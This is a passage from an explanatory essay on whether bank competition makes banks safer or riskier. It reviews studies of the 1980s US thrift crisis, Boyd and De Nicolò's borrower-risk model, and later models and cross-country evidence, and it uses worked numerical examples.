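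Keeley's evidence that competition reduces franchise value is more convincing than his evidence that low franchise value causes risk-taking, because the first draws on changes in branching laws. A legislature's decision to allow more branches doesn't depend on one bank's bad loans.

His sample also contained no thrifts, though writers often cite him to explain the thrift crisis. He explained that crisis differently in *The Thrift Insurance Crisis*, written with Jonathan Neuberger. In their account, the rise in interest rates was the catalyst, and forbearance let weak thrifts take more risk. Competition from banks and other mortgage lenders then made matters worse by reducing thrifts' margins.

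### Texas thrifts after the property crash

*Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) tested both links in the argument on thrifts, using the collapse of the Texas property market. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and a federal tax reform that year made property a less attractive investment. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. The average Texas thrift earned 0.22% of its assets in 1984 and lost 0.22% in 1986.

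To study the link between competition and franchise value, Gan compared 259 Texas thrifts in 1984, before the crash. Gan measured competition by the number of thrifts in each town. This measure is more informative for thrifts than for most banks, because for many years thrifts could lend only within 50 miles of their home offices, and their markets remained local. Few thrifts had traded shares, so Gan used return on assets before the crash as a stand-in for franchise value.

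City thrifts with more rivals earned less. The estimate implies that adding a second thrift to a town with only one reduced returns by about 0.7% of assets. That is large compared with the average return, although the regression as a whole explained only 6% of the differences between city thrifts. Gan found no clear effect in rural areas, where 85% of thrifts had no local rival.

The second link, between franchise value and risk, was harder to test because ordinary comparisons don't separate franchise value from the value of deposit insurance or from past luck. Gan used the prediction, from Suarez and others, that banks choose one extreme of risk or the other. A shock that wipes out current profits should push thrifts with good prospects towards safety and those with poor prospects towards gambling. Risk should therefore fall more steeply with franchise value during the crash than before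 it. Errors in measuring franchise value matter less in this test if they are about the same before and during the crash.

Gan measured risk by the share of assets that a thrift invested directly in property and by its use of brokered deposits. Brokers gather these deposits from savers across the country and place them in large bundles with institutions that pay high rates.

| Average share of assets | 1984 | 1987 |
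|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment, Texas | 0.96% | 2.28% |
| Direct property investment, rest of the US | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits, Texas | 3.96% | 7.68% |
| Brokered deposits, rest of the US | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Direct investments look small, but they often led to much larger loans. A thrift might put $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership the money for land and construction.

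Texas thrifts also became more different from one another, as the theory predicts, and those in cities with lower predicted franchise value were more likely to increase their risk. During the crash, each extra percentage point of predicted return was associated with about 0.6 percentage points less direct property investment, compared with the relationship in other years. The result for brokered deposits was weaker and became statistically significant only when Gan controlled for how much each thrift had borrowed.

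Outside the crash years, however, Gan found no significant relation between franchise value and risk. Thrifts that failed had about the same predicted franchise value as those that survived, which Gan attributes to forbearance, since regulators rather than market forces decided which thrifts failed. Direct property investment, one of the risk measures, may also be an unreliable sign of gambling. Brewer and Mondschean found that it was associated with less volatile share prices among 75 listed thrifts between 1987 and 1989, though Texas may have been different.

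### What investors thought of the new assets

If thrifts were exploiting deposit insurance, their shares should have risen when they took more risk, at least if they were close to insolvency. Brewer tested this in a 1992 study that Brewer and Mondschean summarise. He followed 63 listed thrifts and their holding companies from 1981 to 1987 and ranked them by risk of failure, which he estimated from the average and volatility of their share returns.

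Among the riskiest 40% of thrifts, share prices rose when a thrift moved money out of home mortgages and into commercial mortgages, land and development loans or loans unrelated to property. The same changes had no detectable effect on share prices among the safest 40%. If the new loans had simply been good business, share prices at the safest thrifts should have risen too. This suggests that shareholders in the riskiest thrifts expected to keep the gains and leave FSLIC with the losses.

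The thrifts that Brewer classed as high-risk at the end of 1987 already had much less capital than other thrifts in 1984, measured by the market value of their shares. They were therefore weak before they made many of their risky investments.

Brewer and Mondschean also tested whether outsiders could see the risk when thrifts took it. In their 1987–89 sample, thrifts with more land and development loans or more junk bonds (high-interest bonds from companies with poor credit) paid higher interest on uninsured certificates of deposit. For junk bonds, this was true even before their prices fell in 1989. Buying junk bonds raised share returns only at thrifts with little capital (less than 3% of assets). These findings are evidence against the idea that thrifts made reasonable investments and were unlucky. They do not show that competition was responsible, because the thrifts that gained from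 risk were those short of capital, whatever the state of their local market.

### Little left to lose, or nothing

Competition and past losses can lead to the same behaviour for different reasons. The owners of a thrift with assets of 105, deposits of 100 and a franchise worth 10 lose 15 if it fails. If new competitors halve the franchise's value, the owners would still lose 10, which may or may not be enough to keep them careful.

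Suppose instead that competition doesn't change but a rise in interest rates cuts the assets to 90, wiping out the owners' capital. If they lend safely, the thrift stays insolvent and they lose the franchise once the regulator closes the thrift. A gamble that is equally likely to leave assets of 110 or 70 gives them a 50% chance of regaining 10 of capital and keeping the franchise. A more valuable franchise then makes gambling *more* attractive, because winning is the only way to keep it. The franchise still gives the owners a reason for caution only if they expect the regulator to let the insolvent thrift stay open.

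The order of events suggests that past losses were the main cause. According to the Chicago Fed, most of the thrifts that expanded into new activities after the 1982 Act were already insolvent when they began. The most insolvent thrifts in 1990 had also been the most insolvent in 1982.

Healthy thrifts faced the same national rules as weak ones and many of the same competitors, so if competition had been the main cause of the gambling, many of them should have gambled too. The Chicago Fed cites a study by George Benston and Michael Koehn in which moves into new activities made share prices more volatile at weak thrifts but less volatile at healthy ones. Brewer's results are similar. He also found that new activities reduced risk at bank holding companies, which the Chicago Fed attributes to the companies' creditors, who had suffered real losses and so had reason to be vigilant.

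Gan provides the best evidence that competition had an effect of its own. Among city thrifts, the number of local rivals accounted for much of the difference in predicted franchise value, and the results held when Gan allowed for borrowing. But only five Texas thrifts were listed on the stock market, so Gan had to use book values, which concealed losses on old mortgages. If thrifts with more local rivals had larger hidden losses, some of the effect Gan attributed to competition could have come from insolvency.

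Forbearance, or letting insolvent thrifts stay open, explains more of the cost than any other single factor. Brewer and Mondschean cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that over half of the $127 billion cost of resolving thrifts from 1980 to 1990 came from not closing them in the year they became insolvent on their own books. Of the thrifts that were insolvent in 1988, 45% had been insolvent for at least four years. James Barth, a former research director at the thrift regulator, concluded that delay added more to the losses than deregulation did. Delay also undermines the premise that owners lose their rents when a thrift fails, because these owners kept their thrifts after insolvency.

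Some owners may have been looting their savings and loans rather than gambling with them. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argue that when the government guarantees a firm's debts and lax accounting lets the owners pay themselves more than the firm is worth, the owners do best by taking the money and letting the firm go bankrupt. They then care only about how much they can take out now, because the firm's later earnings will go to its creditors.

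Development loans suited this purpose. A thrift could lend 112 for a project that cost 100, with the extra 12 covering the thrift's fee and the first two years of interest. The thrift would report the 12 as income, although it had only received its own money back, and could pay part of it to shareholders. The borrower could not miss a payment in those two years because the loan already covered the interest. If the building then turned out to be worth 60, the insurer bore the loss and the shareholders kept their dividends.

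A gambler wants the project being financed to succeed and so has reason to check the developer and the site, but a looter has no such reason. Akerlof and Romer cite thrifts that lent with almost no checks as evidence of looting. Their argument fits the worst cases well, but it cannot explain the industry's losses in 1981 and 1982, which came from ordinary mortgages to borrowers who were paying.

Regional property crashes explain much of where and when thrifts failed. Eccles and O'Keefe, in *Understanding the Experience of Converted New England Savings Banks*, describe a pattern that recurred from the mid-1980s, in which lenders grew quickly by financing whatever was driving the local boom, and their loans went bad when the regional economy turned down. Even careful lenders would have lost money in Texas after 1986. But bad luck with property doesn't explain why the average Texas thrift more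 than doubled its share of direct property investment while the market was falling.

Akerlof and Romer argue that thrifts' reckless lending made the crash in prices worse by keeping builders at work in Dallas long after offices there stood empty. Gan treats the crash as external to the thrifts. The oil price and the tax reform certainly were, but the test is less reliable to the extent that thrifts had inflated the market themselves.

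These causes overlap, so their shares of the cost cannot simply be added up. The cost of delay includes what thrifts lost by gambling, and what their owners looted, while regulators left them open. Still, the interest-rate rise accounts for most of the original insolvencies, and delay for more than half of the eventual bill. Competition helped cause the first losses by forcing thrifts to pay market rates, and Gan's results suggest that it later encouraged some city thrifts to take more risk. Keeley's large banks are better evidence for the franchise-value argument than the thrifts are, because only a small part of the banking industry was insolvent at any one time. However, he observed thinner capital and more expensive borrowing, which are signs of a greater risk of failure, rather than actual failures.

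## The case that competition makes banks safer

Supporters of the competition-stability view argue that banks with few rivals charge too much interest, which pushes careful borrowers to take bigger risks. Most of a bank's money goes into loans, and the borrower decides how much risk to take with the money. The competition-fragility view instead assumes that the bank chooses its own risk, as the Texas thrifts did when they invested in property.

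Boyd and De Nicolò built this argument into a model in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They thought the older theory had strongly influenced regulators and central bankers despite mixed evidence for it. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolò and Boyd, 2003), they also wrote that the older theory had encouraged responding to banking instability with mergers that reduced competition.

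### Why expensive loans make borrowers gamble

The borrower in the model is an entrepreneur with no money, who takes out a loan of fixed size and chooses a project. If the project succeeds it returns S, and if it fails it returns nothing. The probability of success, p(S), falls as S rises. The bank can see whether a project succeeded but not which one the entrepreneur chose. The entrepreneur repays r_L if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and so chooses S to maximise

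p(S) × (S − r_L)

At the best choice, a slightly higher target brings no further gain:

p(S) = −p′(S) × (S − r_L)

The left side is the benefit of raising the target by one unit, which the entrepreneur receives only if the project succeeds. The right side is the cost, which is the fall in the probability of success multiplied by the profit from success. A higher loan rate reduces that profit, so the entrepreneur loses less by raising the target. Rearranging gives S + p(S)/p′(S) = r_L. The left side of this equation rises with S, so a higher loan rate always leads to a riskier project.

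Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can aim for a return of 12% or more. A project with a 12% target always succeeds. Each extra percentage point lowers the probability of success by 12.5 points, so a 20% target always fails. The firm's average profit is then:

| Loan rate | 12% target | 13% target | 14% target | 15% target | Firm's choice | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.00 | 7.88 | 7.50 | 6.88 | 12% | 0% |
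| 6% | 6.00 | 6.13 | 6.00 | 5.63 | 13% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 4.00 | 4.38 | 4.50 | 4.38 | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.00 | 2.63 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 15% | 37.5% |

At a loan rate of 4%, the firm keeps 8 from the safe project and won't risk losing it. At 8%, it keeps only 4, so it becomes worth choosing a project with a one-in-four chance of failure.

The idea that interest rates affect borrowers' behaviour goes back to Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss in 1981. High rates also change who borrows. A shopkeeper whose plan is certain to earn 7% won't take a loan at 8%, but one with a risky plan that might earn 30% still will.

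### More banks, cheaper loans

Boyd and De Nicolò put these borrowers in a market with a given number of banks. The banks raise insured deposits and lend them out, and each decides how much to lend, knowing how borrowers will respond to the loan rate. All the projects succeed or fail together, so a bank fails exactly when its borrowers do.

Suppose deposits cost 2%, and firms like the one above want 60 of loans in total at a rate of 6% and 80 at 4%, with demand changing at the same pace at other rates. The outcome depends on the number of banks:

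| Banks | Loan rate | Margin on repaid loans | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 1% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

A single bank could charge 4% and never fail, earning 1.6 a year. It charges 6.1% because that earns 2.1 a year on average, including the years when nobody repays. With four banks, competition pushes the rate down to 4%. Margins halve, but the banks never fail, which is the opposite of what the competition-fragility view predicts.

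### What changed from the older model

Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, describe the 2005 model as Allen and Gale's model of deposit competition with one modification, the addition of a loan market. In the older model a bank invests its deposits directly and keeps whatever the investment earns above the deposit rate, r_D. Its best choice satisfies

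S + p(S)/p′(S) = r_D

This is the borrower's condition with the deposit rate in place of the loan rate. The table of the firm's choices would therefore also describe such a bank if the first column showed deposit rates.

In both models, whoever chooses the project takes more risk when their own debt becomes more expensive. Competition raises the rates banks pay depositors and lowers the rates borrowers pay banks. The older model therefore predicts that competition increases risk, because the bank chooses the project, while Boyd and De Nicolò's newer model predicts that it reduces risk, because the borrower chooses. Competition still squeezes the bank's margins in the newer model, but the bank cannot respond by buying a riskier asset. It can influence risk only through the rate it charges borrowers.

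Each model describes part of what real banks do. A thrift that bought junk bonds or took a stake in a property partnership was choosing its own risk, as in the older model. A bank that lends to a small manufacturer has less control over the risk, so the newer model fits it better. Whether competition makes a bank safer or riskier may therefore depend on what the bank holds.

Boyd and colleagues extended the model in 2007 by letting banks hold safe government bonds as well as loans. Once banks are lending and running some risk of failure, more rivals still make them safer. But when there are few banks, each may do best by making no loans. The rate it would want to charge would make borrowers so reckless that the bank would probably fail and lose its profit on cheap deposits. This bank is cautious for much the same reason as Keeley's banks, which is that it has deposit profits to protect. Boyd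 and colleagues looked for unusually large bond holdings in very concentrated markets and found none.

They also tested the main prediction on about 2,500 small American banks, each with offices in only one rural county, in 2003. Banks in more concentrated counties had lower Z-scores, which indicates a greater risk of failure. These banks earned more and held about as much capital as the others, but the volatility of their returns outweighed the extra profit. A second sample, of banks in 134 countries outside the main rich economies, gave the same result for 1993 to 2004.

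These findings are more persuasive because higher profits by themselves raise the Z-score. However, the average American bank in the sample had a Z-score of about 36, so few were near failure. The tests also relate risk to concentration rather than to loan rates, so they don't show that borrowers were gambling. Returns might be volatile in a county with few banks because the county depends on one crop, although Boyd and colleagues controlled for unemployment and the size of the farm population.

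### When cheaper loans are not enough

Interest from borrowers who repay helps cover losses from those who don't, and competition reduces that income. Suppose a bank lends 100 at 8%, and in a bad year 10% of its loans default and become worthless. It collects 7.2 in interest and loses 10, a shortfall of 2.8 before it pays depositors interest. If competition cuts the rate to 6% and defaults fall to 9%, the shortfall grows to about 3.5. The bank is better off than it was at 8% only if defaults fall below about 8.3%.

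In Boyd and De Nicolò's model, all loans succeed or fail together, so in a bad year a bank has no interest from other borrowers to absorb its losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo later modelled what happens when only some loans default. Stefan Arping's *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* finds that thinner margins can make failure such an immediate threat that banks choose safer loans. The banks in his model still become less stable overall, because the lost income raises their risk of failure more than the safer loans reduce it.

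The result also depends on borrowers responding strongly to interest rates, and a small change to the first example removes that response. Suppose the firm puts in 5 of its own money and borrows 95. At a loan rate of 8%, the safe project now leaves it with 9.4, while aiming for 13% leaves it with 9.1 on average. The firm stays with the safe project because failure would cost it its own 5 as well as its profit. Real lenders often ask for a much larger stake, and they take collateral and restrict how borrowers use the money. The effect should be strongest for new firms with little of their own to lose and weak for a household with a large down payment on its home.

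Competition may weaken banks' oversight of borrowers. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) summarises research on banks that learn about their customers over years of lending to them. If those customers can easily leave for a rival, the bank has less reason to pay for screening and monitoring. Loans would then be cheaper but less carefully made.

Market power does not always mean high loan rates. Brown (2014), in *Bank Competition and Loan Market Risk Taking*, points out that a dominant bank may keep its rates low to discourage new rivals, or because banks in concentrated markets have lower costs. Its borrowers would then have no extra reason to take risks.

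Boyd and De Nicolò's banks also operate for a single period, so they have no franchise value. Suppose instead that the only bank in the second example expects to stay in business, loses everything if it fails, and discounts each year's profits by a factor of 0.9. If it charges 4%, it earns 1.6 a year without risk, and its future profits are worth 14.4. Raising the rate to 6.1% would add 0.5 to this year's average profit but create a 13% chance of losing the 14.4, an expected cost of 1.9. The bank therefore charges 4% even though it has no rivals, and adding more banks would not reduce risk. Franchise value can restrain a bank even when its borrowers choose the projects, provided the bank understands how they respond to its rates.

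### Inefficient managers and weak banks

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Applied to banking, his remark suggests that managers without serious rivals let costs rise and lend carelessly, because a protected bank can survive both. Allen and Gale cite a survey in which the average bank's costs are 10% or 20% above those of the best-run banks. If a bank's annual costs are 3% of its assets, and that is 15% more than a well-run bank would spend, it wastes about 0.4% of its assets a year. Saving that money for five years could add capital equal to 2% of assets.

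In Boyd and colleagues' American sample, banks with high costs relative to their income had lower Z-scores and more volatile returns. But high costs automatically lower the Z-score because they reduce profits. Banks in concentrated counties were also more profitable than others, so any waste by their managers did not use up all the rents.

Better evidence comes from states that relaxed their restrictions on competition between banks. Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks in those states had fewer bad loans afterward. Jiang and colleagues caution that something else about the states could have influenced both when they deregulated and the quality of their banks' loans.

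Managers who enjoy a quiet life have a strong reason to keep their jobs, and might turn down gambles that shareholders would like them to take. Stronger competition could make these managers both work harder and take more risk.

Competition can also make the banking system safer by removing weak banks before a crisis does. Carlson and Mitchener (2009), in *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline*, studied California in the 1920s and 1930s. Most American banks then had a single office, but large branch networks developed early in California. When a network opened a branch near a small local bank, the local bank usually changed its operations in ways that suggest it became more efficient. Local banks that faced this competition were more likely to survive the Depression than those that did not face it.

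The same two economists had earlier studied nationally chartered banks across the country. They found that branching forced weak banks out and made the system more stable, without necessarily making the branch networks themselves safer. This separates the effect of competition from diversification, a more familiar advantage of branching, in which a bank with offices in many towns doesn't depend on one local economy. A single-office bank doesn't become more diversified when a rival opens nearby.

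However, the networks chose where to open, and if they preferred prosperous towns, local banks there might have survived anyway. Federal deposit insurance also did not begin until 1934. Before then, a weak bank that lost its depositors' confidence lost its funding. But the insolvent thrifts of the 1980s could keep attracting insured deposits until regulators closed them, so competition removes weak banks only if the authorities let them close.

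### Judging banks against their rivals

Suppose a town's only bank loses 2% of its loans in a recession. Its owners and supervisors can't easily tell whether the manager lent badly or the recession was severe. If five similar banks lost only 0.5%, they have reason to suspect the manager. Jiang and colleagues trace this argument to work by Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz in 1983. They also cite their own earlier finding that competition made American banking companies less likely to manipulate their accounts, which should make comparisons more reliable.

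Comparing banks helps only if someone acts on the comparison, and insured depositors have little reason to. It can also encourage managers to copy one another, since a manager who makes the same bad loans as everyone else doesn't stand out. A supervisor who compares banks would then miss a risk that they all share. In their own test, Jiang and colleagues found that competition increased banks' risk overall, so any gain from easier comparison did not offset competition's other effects.

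### Banks too big to fail

Where a few banks dominate, the failure of any one of them could do so much damage that lenders expect the government to step in. In 1984 the FDIC protected all the depositors and other creditors of Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, including those owed far more than the insurance limit. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, then indicated to Congress that the authorities would not let the eleven largest banks fail either.

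Lenders charge a bank less for risk when they expect the government to rescue it. Suppose a bank borrows 100 from uninsured lenders and has a one-in-ten chance of failing and repaying only 70. Lenders who would accept no interest on a safe loan need about 3.3% to make up for the possible loss. If they think the government would repay the full 100 in four failures out of five, they need only about 0.7%. The bank then pays little for the extra risk, just as an insured bank does under a flat premium.

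Continental's shareholders lost almost everything, though. A rescue that protects only creditors therefore keeps the deterrent Suarez wanted, because the owners still lose the franchise.

The argument concerns size, however, and several giant banks can compete fiercely across a country, while a tiny bank may have no local competitors because it is the only one in a remote town. Breaking up large banks also might not end the expectation of rescue, because governments hesitate to close many small institutions at once, as American regulators hesitated to close the insolvent thrifts. Allen and Gale also cite a study of 79 countries by Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine, which found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held more of the market. If expected rescues do make large banks more reckless, something else about concentrated systems seems to have outweighed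 that effect in those countries.

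## The case that the effect depends on the market and the rules

The third view is that competition can make banks safer or more fragile, depending on their borrowers, their funding and the rules they operate under. Much of this view began as a correction to Boyd and De Nicolò's model, in which all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together. In 2010 Martinez-Miera and Repullo dropped that assumption but kept the idea that cheaper loans make borrowers more careful.

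### When only some loans default

In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on its own luck and partly on conditions that affect every borrower, such as a recession that hurts all firms but ruins only some of them. The bank fails if the income from borrowers who repay does not cover the losses on those who default.

Suppose deposits cost 2%, the bank has no capital, and it recovers half of any loan that defaults. At a loan rate of 8%, a repaid loan of 100 leaves the bank with 6 after it pays depositors, while a defaulted loan costs it 52. The bank survives as long as no more than 10.3% of its loans default. At a loan rate of 5%, a repaid loan leaves only 3, and the bank survives only if no more than 5.5% of its loans default. Competition that cuts the rate from 8% to 5% therefore makes the bank safer only if it also cuts defaults in bad years by nearly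 half.

The table extends the example to other loan rates, with competition increasing down the rows. The average default rates are invented and assume that borrowers respond less and less as loans get cheaper. The last column uses a formula like Martinez-Miera and Repullo's, with a correlation of 0.2 between borrowers' fortunes.

| Loan rate | Average share of loans that default | Largest share the bank survives | Chance of bank failure if all loans default together | Chance of bank failure if only some default |
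|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 13.3% | 7% | 14% |
| 8% | 4% | 10.3% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 4% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 3% | 1% | 1.9% | 1% | 15% |

If all loans default together, the interest rate affects the bank's safety only by changing how borrowers behave, and more competition always makes the bank safer, as Boyd and De Nicolò found. If only some loans default, the bank's chance of failure falls from 14% to 5% as competition increases, then rises to 15%. Martinez-Miera and Repullo generally find this U shape. A new competitor does a lot to improve borrowers' behaviour when there are few banks and loans are expensive. Once there are many banks, borrowers are already about as careful as they will get, so another competitor mainly reduces the income that covers losses.

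The U shape does not always appear. If borrowers hardly respond to interest rates, the only remaining effect of competition is to reduce the bank's income, so it raises the risk of failure from the start. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, a large bank's default rate would be almost exactly the average every year, and the bank would survive at every loan rate in the table.

### How borrowing moves the turning point

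Freixas and Ma (2014), in *Banking Competition and Stability*, work out where the turning point lies in a related model. Their firms put more effort into a project when they keep more of its profit. For a bank with a fixed amount of debt, the probability of staying solvent is proportional to

(r − L) × (x − r) / r

The bank is safest when r² = xL, where r is what a borrower owes for each unit lent, including interest, L is what the bank owes for each unit it has lent, and x is what a successful project returns. A low loan rate leaves the bank with little margin, and a high one leaves the borrower with little profit to work for. More competition therefore reduces the risk of insolvency when the loan rate is above that level and increases it when the rate is below.

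The safest loan rate therefore depends on how profitable borrowers are and how much the bank has borrowed:

| Bank's debt per 100 of loans | Projects return 15% | Projects return 20% | Projects return 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| 90 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

These results show that competition is more dangerous when borrowers are very profitable. A firm that expects to earn 30% has plenty to lose whether it pays 6% or 9% on its loan, so a lower rate barely changes its behaviour and mostly reduces the bank's income. Freixas and Ma infer that competition threatens stability in booms and helps it in slumps. The results are not estimates for real banks, since the model sets the market interest rate at zero.

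The table also shows that a better-capitalised bank can withstand more competition. If projects return 20% and competition pushes the loan rate down from 6.8% to 3.9%, failure becomes more likely for the bank with debt of 95 but less likely for the bank with debt of 90.

The source of the debt matters too. If enough uninsured lenders withdraw early, the bank has to sell loans at a discount and may fail even though it could have repaid everyone in time. When the bank's debt is fixed, competition always increases this danger, because thinner margins leave less to absorb the losses on these sales. As competition increases, some banks therefore become less likely to be insolvent but more likely to fail overall.

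In Freixas and Ma's model, a bank has a fixed amount of insured deposits but can choose how much to borrow from uninsured lenders, who charge for the risk of losing their money. As margins shrink, the bank borrows less from these lenders, which offsets part of the added risk. The turning point then depends only on insured deposits. With projects returning 20%, a bank with insured deposits of 95 per 100 of loans is still safest at a loan rate of 6.8%, while one with insured deposits of 80 becomes safer with every cut in the loan rate, down to zero.

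According to these formulas, competition is most dangerous for banks that have thin margins and rely on insured deposits, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. The result depends on uninsured lenders charging for risk. If these lenders expect the government to rescue the bank, as many did after Continental Illinois, the bank has less reason to cut its borrowing when margins shrink.

### Safer loans, weaker banks

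Arping (2014), in *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?*, an earlier version of *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, explains how thinner margins can lead a bank to make safer loans and still become more likely to fail. The bank chooses its own risk and has a franchise to protect. A prudent bank never fails in Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz's model, but in Arping's even a careful bank can fail through bad luck, because its risky loans can return anything from nothing up to a maximum. Closer monitoring raises the maximum and makes bad outcomes less likely.

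Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, some safe assets, and risky loans that are equally likely to return any amount from 0 to 200, or from 0 to 220 if the bank monitors them closely. It fails if the loan returns and the safe assets together are worth less than it owes depositors. The table shows what happens when competition raises the deposit rate from 1% to 3%, for a strong bank with safe assets worth 99 and a weak one with safe assets worth 51.

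| Bank and deposit rate | Debt not covered by safe assets | Chance of failure, normal monitoring | Chance of failure, close monitoring | Reduction from close monitoring (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 1% | 2 | 1.00% | 0.91% | 0.09 |
| Strong, 3% | 4 | 2.00% | 1.82% | 0.18 |
| Weak, 1% | 50 | 25.0% | 22.7% | 2.27 |
| Weak, 3% | 52 | 26.0% | 23.6% | 2.36 |

For the strong bank, competition doubles the protection that close monitoring gives the franchise, so the bank has more reason to monitor closely unless competition also cuts franchise value by more than half. For the weak bank, the protection grows by only 4%, so a fall in franchise value of more than about 4% gives it less reason to monitor closely. This calculation leaves out the fact that a more indebted bank passes more of its losses to the insurer. Arping concludes that banks with strong balance sheets respond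 to competition by taking less risk, while those with weak ones may take more.

If competition leads the strong bank to switch from normal to close monitoring, its chance of failure still rises from 1.00% to 1.82%. Arping proves that, in his model, the extra care never fully offsets the thinner margin. The bank becomes more careful only because it is in more danger, so it would have no reason for the extra care if that care removed the danger.

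Few real banks resemble the strong bank in the table, because most owe far more than their safe assets could cover. Arping's result is therefore more useful as a warning about measurement than as a prediction that competition will make bankers cautious. Supervisors who see loan quality improve after a market opens to competition might wrongly conclude that the banks are safer, and so might researchers who measure risk by bad loans alone.

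Arping also finds that owners of a very profitable bank choose to hold more capital than the rules require, because it protects the franchise, while owners of a bank with little franchise value hold the minimum. But if a regulator raises the minimum far enough, even these owners may choose to exceed it, because they then have a lot of their own money to protect. This part of the model assumes that capital is cheap up to some limit, whereas Hellmann and colleagues assume that it is expensive.

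### Why countries differ

If the effect of competition depends on borrowers and rules, it should vary across countries. Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, tested this with 80,822 yearly observations of banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009. They measured each bank's market power with the Lerner index and its safety with the Z-score. They compared each bank only with others in the same country and year, so a national recession or a change in the law could not produce the result by itself.

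Banks with more market power were safer on average. In a country with average rules and institutions, a one-standard-deviation loss of market power was associated with a 17.6% lower Z-score. But the effect varied widely between countries. Where it was one standard deviation weaker than average, the same loss of market power was associated with almost no change in the Z-score, and where it was one standard deviation stronger, with a fall of almost 40%.

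Generous deposit insurance was one of the factors most strongly linked to this variation. The relation between market power and safety was more than twice as strong in countries with very generous insurance as in those with very little, which fits the moral hazard argument.

Losing market power also did more harm where the law kept banks out of other business, such as securities and insurance. Such limits leave a bank with fewer ways to replace the income it loses to competitors. They also push banks into the same activities, so many may get into trouble at once. Beck and colleagues estimate that in a country with both generous deposit insurance and tight restrictions on activities, the typical loss of market power lowers the Z-score by 37%. They note that many governments extended deposit insurance during the crisis of 2007–09 and then considered restricting what banks could do.

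Competition also looked more harmful where lenders shared more information about borrowers. A borrower who knows that a default will appear on a shared credit record already has good reason to be careful, so the cheaper loans that competition brings can improve that borrower's behaviour only a little. This shrinks the benefit that Boyd and De Nicolò describe, while the harm from thinner margins remains.

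Banks were safer in countries with stricter capital rules, but, more surprisingly, competition did about as much harm there as elsewhere. This is weak evidence against using capital to offset the harm from competition, because the index records what the rules require, which may differ from how much capital banks hold.

Because the Lerner index and the Z-score both rise with profits, Beck and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the volatility of profits. The average effect was much smaller, and in almost half of the countries greater market power was associated with more volatile profits or made no clear difference. But the country characteristics mattered about as much as before. The study is therefore better evidence that the effect varies with these characteristics than that competition is harmful on average.

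This helps explain why Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal found that competition made banks safer in 134 countries, most of them poorer ones. Such countries tend to have less generous deposit insurance, less information about borrowers and less active stock markets. When Beck and colleagues put those characteristics into their estimates based on profit volatility, the predicted effect of competition switched from making banks riskier to making them safer. When they did the same with the Z-score, the predicted harm from competition shrank but did not reverse.

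Beck and colleagues also found a U-shaped relationship between competition and risk, like the one Martinez-Miera and Repullo predict. Safety rose with market power up to a Lerner index of 0.28, more than twice the average of 0.12, and then began to fall. The fall was statistically significant only above 0.33, which about 5% of observations reached. If this estimate is right, nearly all the banks in the sample were in the range where more competition makes a bank riskier.

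Comparing banks within a country shows whether banks with more pricing power are safer than their neighbours, but not what happens when the country lets in new competitors and every bank loses pricing power at once. A well-run bank may also have both low costs, which raise its Lerner index, and careful lending, which raises its Z-score. Beck and colleagues got similar results when they followed the same banks over time, which accounts for lasting differences in management but not for changes in it.

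### What the rules can change

Regulators could respond to dangerous competition by limiting it, or they could allow it and restrain what banks do. Corbae and Levine (2024), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, compare these options in a model roughly fitted to American data. Banks compete for insured deposits and choose how risky their loans are, as in Allen and Gale's model. But they also have future profits to lose, new banks enter whenever profits justify the cost, and managers care less about the future than shareholders do. Managers value a dollar of next year's profit at 60 cents, compared with about 96 cents for shareholders.

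The model supports the competition-fragility view when nothing restrains the banks. Risk-taking rises with the number of banks, from well below the socially efficient level with one bank to well above it with three. A single bank is too cautious and lends too little because it has so much to protect. If a regulator can set only the cost of entry and cares equally about risk and output, the best choice is two banks instead of the three in the starting case.

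A limit on borrowing works differently because, once it binds, the number of banks no longer affects how risky each bank's loans are. In their model, Corbae and Levine reduce the maximum ratio of deposits to capital from 18.2 to 4.5, which raises the minimum capital from about 5.5 to about 22 per 100 of deposits. Risk-taking falls by 29.7% before any new banks have time to enter. More competition can still lower margins, but owners with so much of their own money at stake don't respond by taking more risk.

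The limit also raises profits, whereas Hellmann and colleagues feared that capital requirements would lower them. In this model a bank cannot raise more capital once it has opened, so it meets the new limit by taking fewer deposits. Because every bank does this, the deposit rate falls and margins widen. The higher profits attract new banks over time, so a safety rule ends up increasing competition. But lending also falls, and the model leaves out the cost of raising new capital, which is central to Hellmann and colleagues' argument.

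Risk-taking falls by only about 2.7% when managers become less short-sighted and value next year's dollar at 65 cents instead of 60. Raising the capital requirement reduces it about eleven times as much, but the changes differ in size, since Corbae and Levine quadruple the requirement and close only about a seventh of the gap between how much managers and shareholders value next year's dollar. Regulators could try to close more of that gap by delaying bonuses, reclaiming them after losses or making managers hold more of their own wealth in the bank. Such rules matter for the franchise-value argument because franchise value cannot restrain managers who expect to leave before the bank fails.

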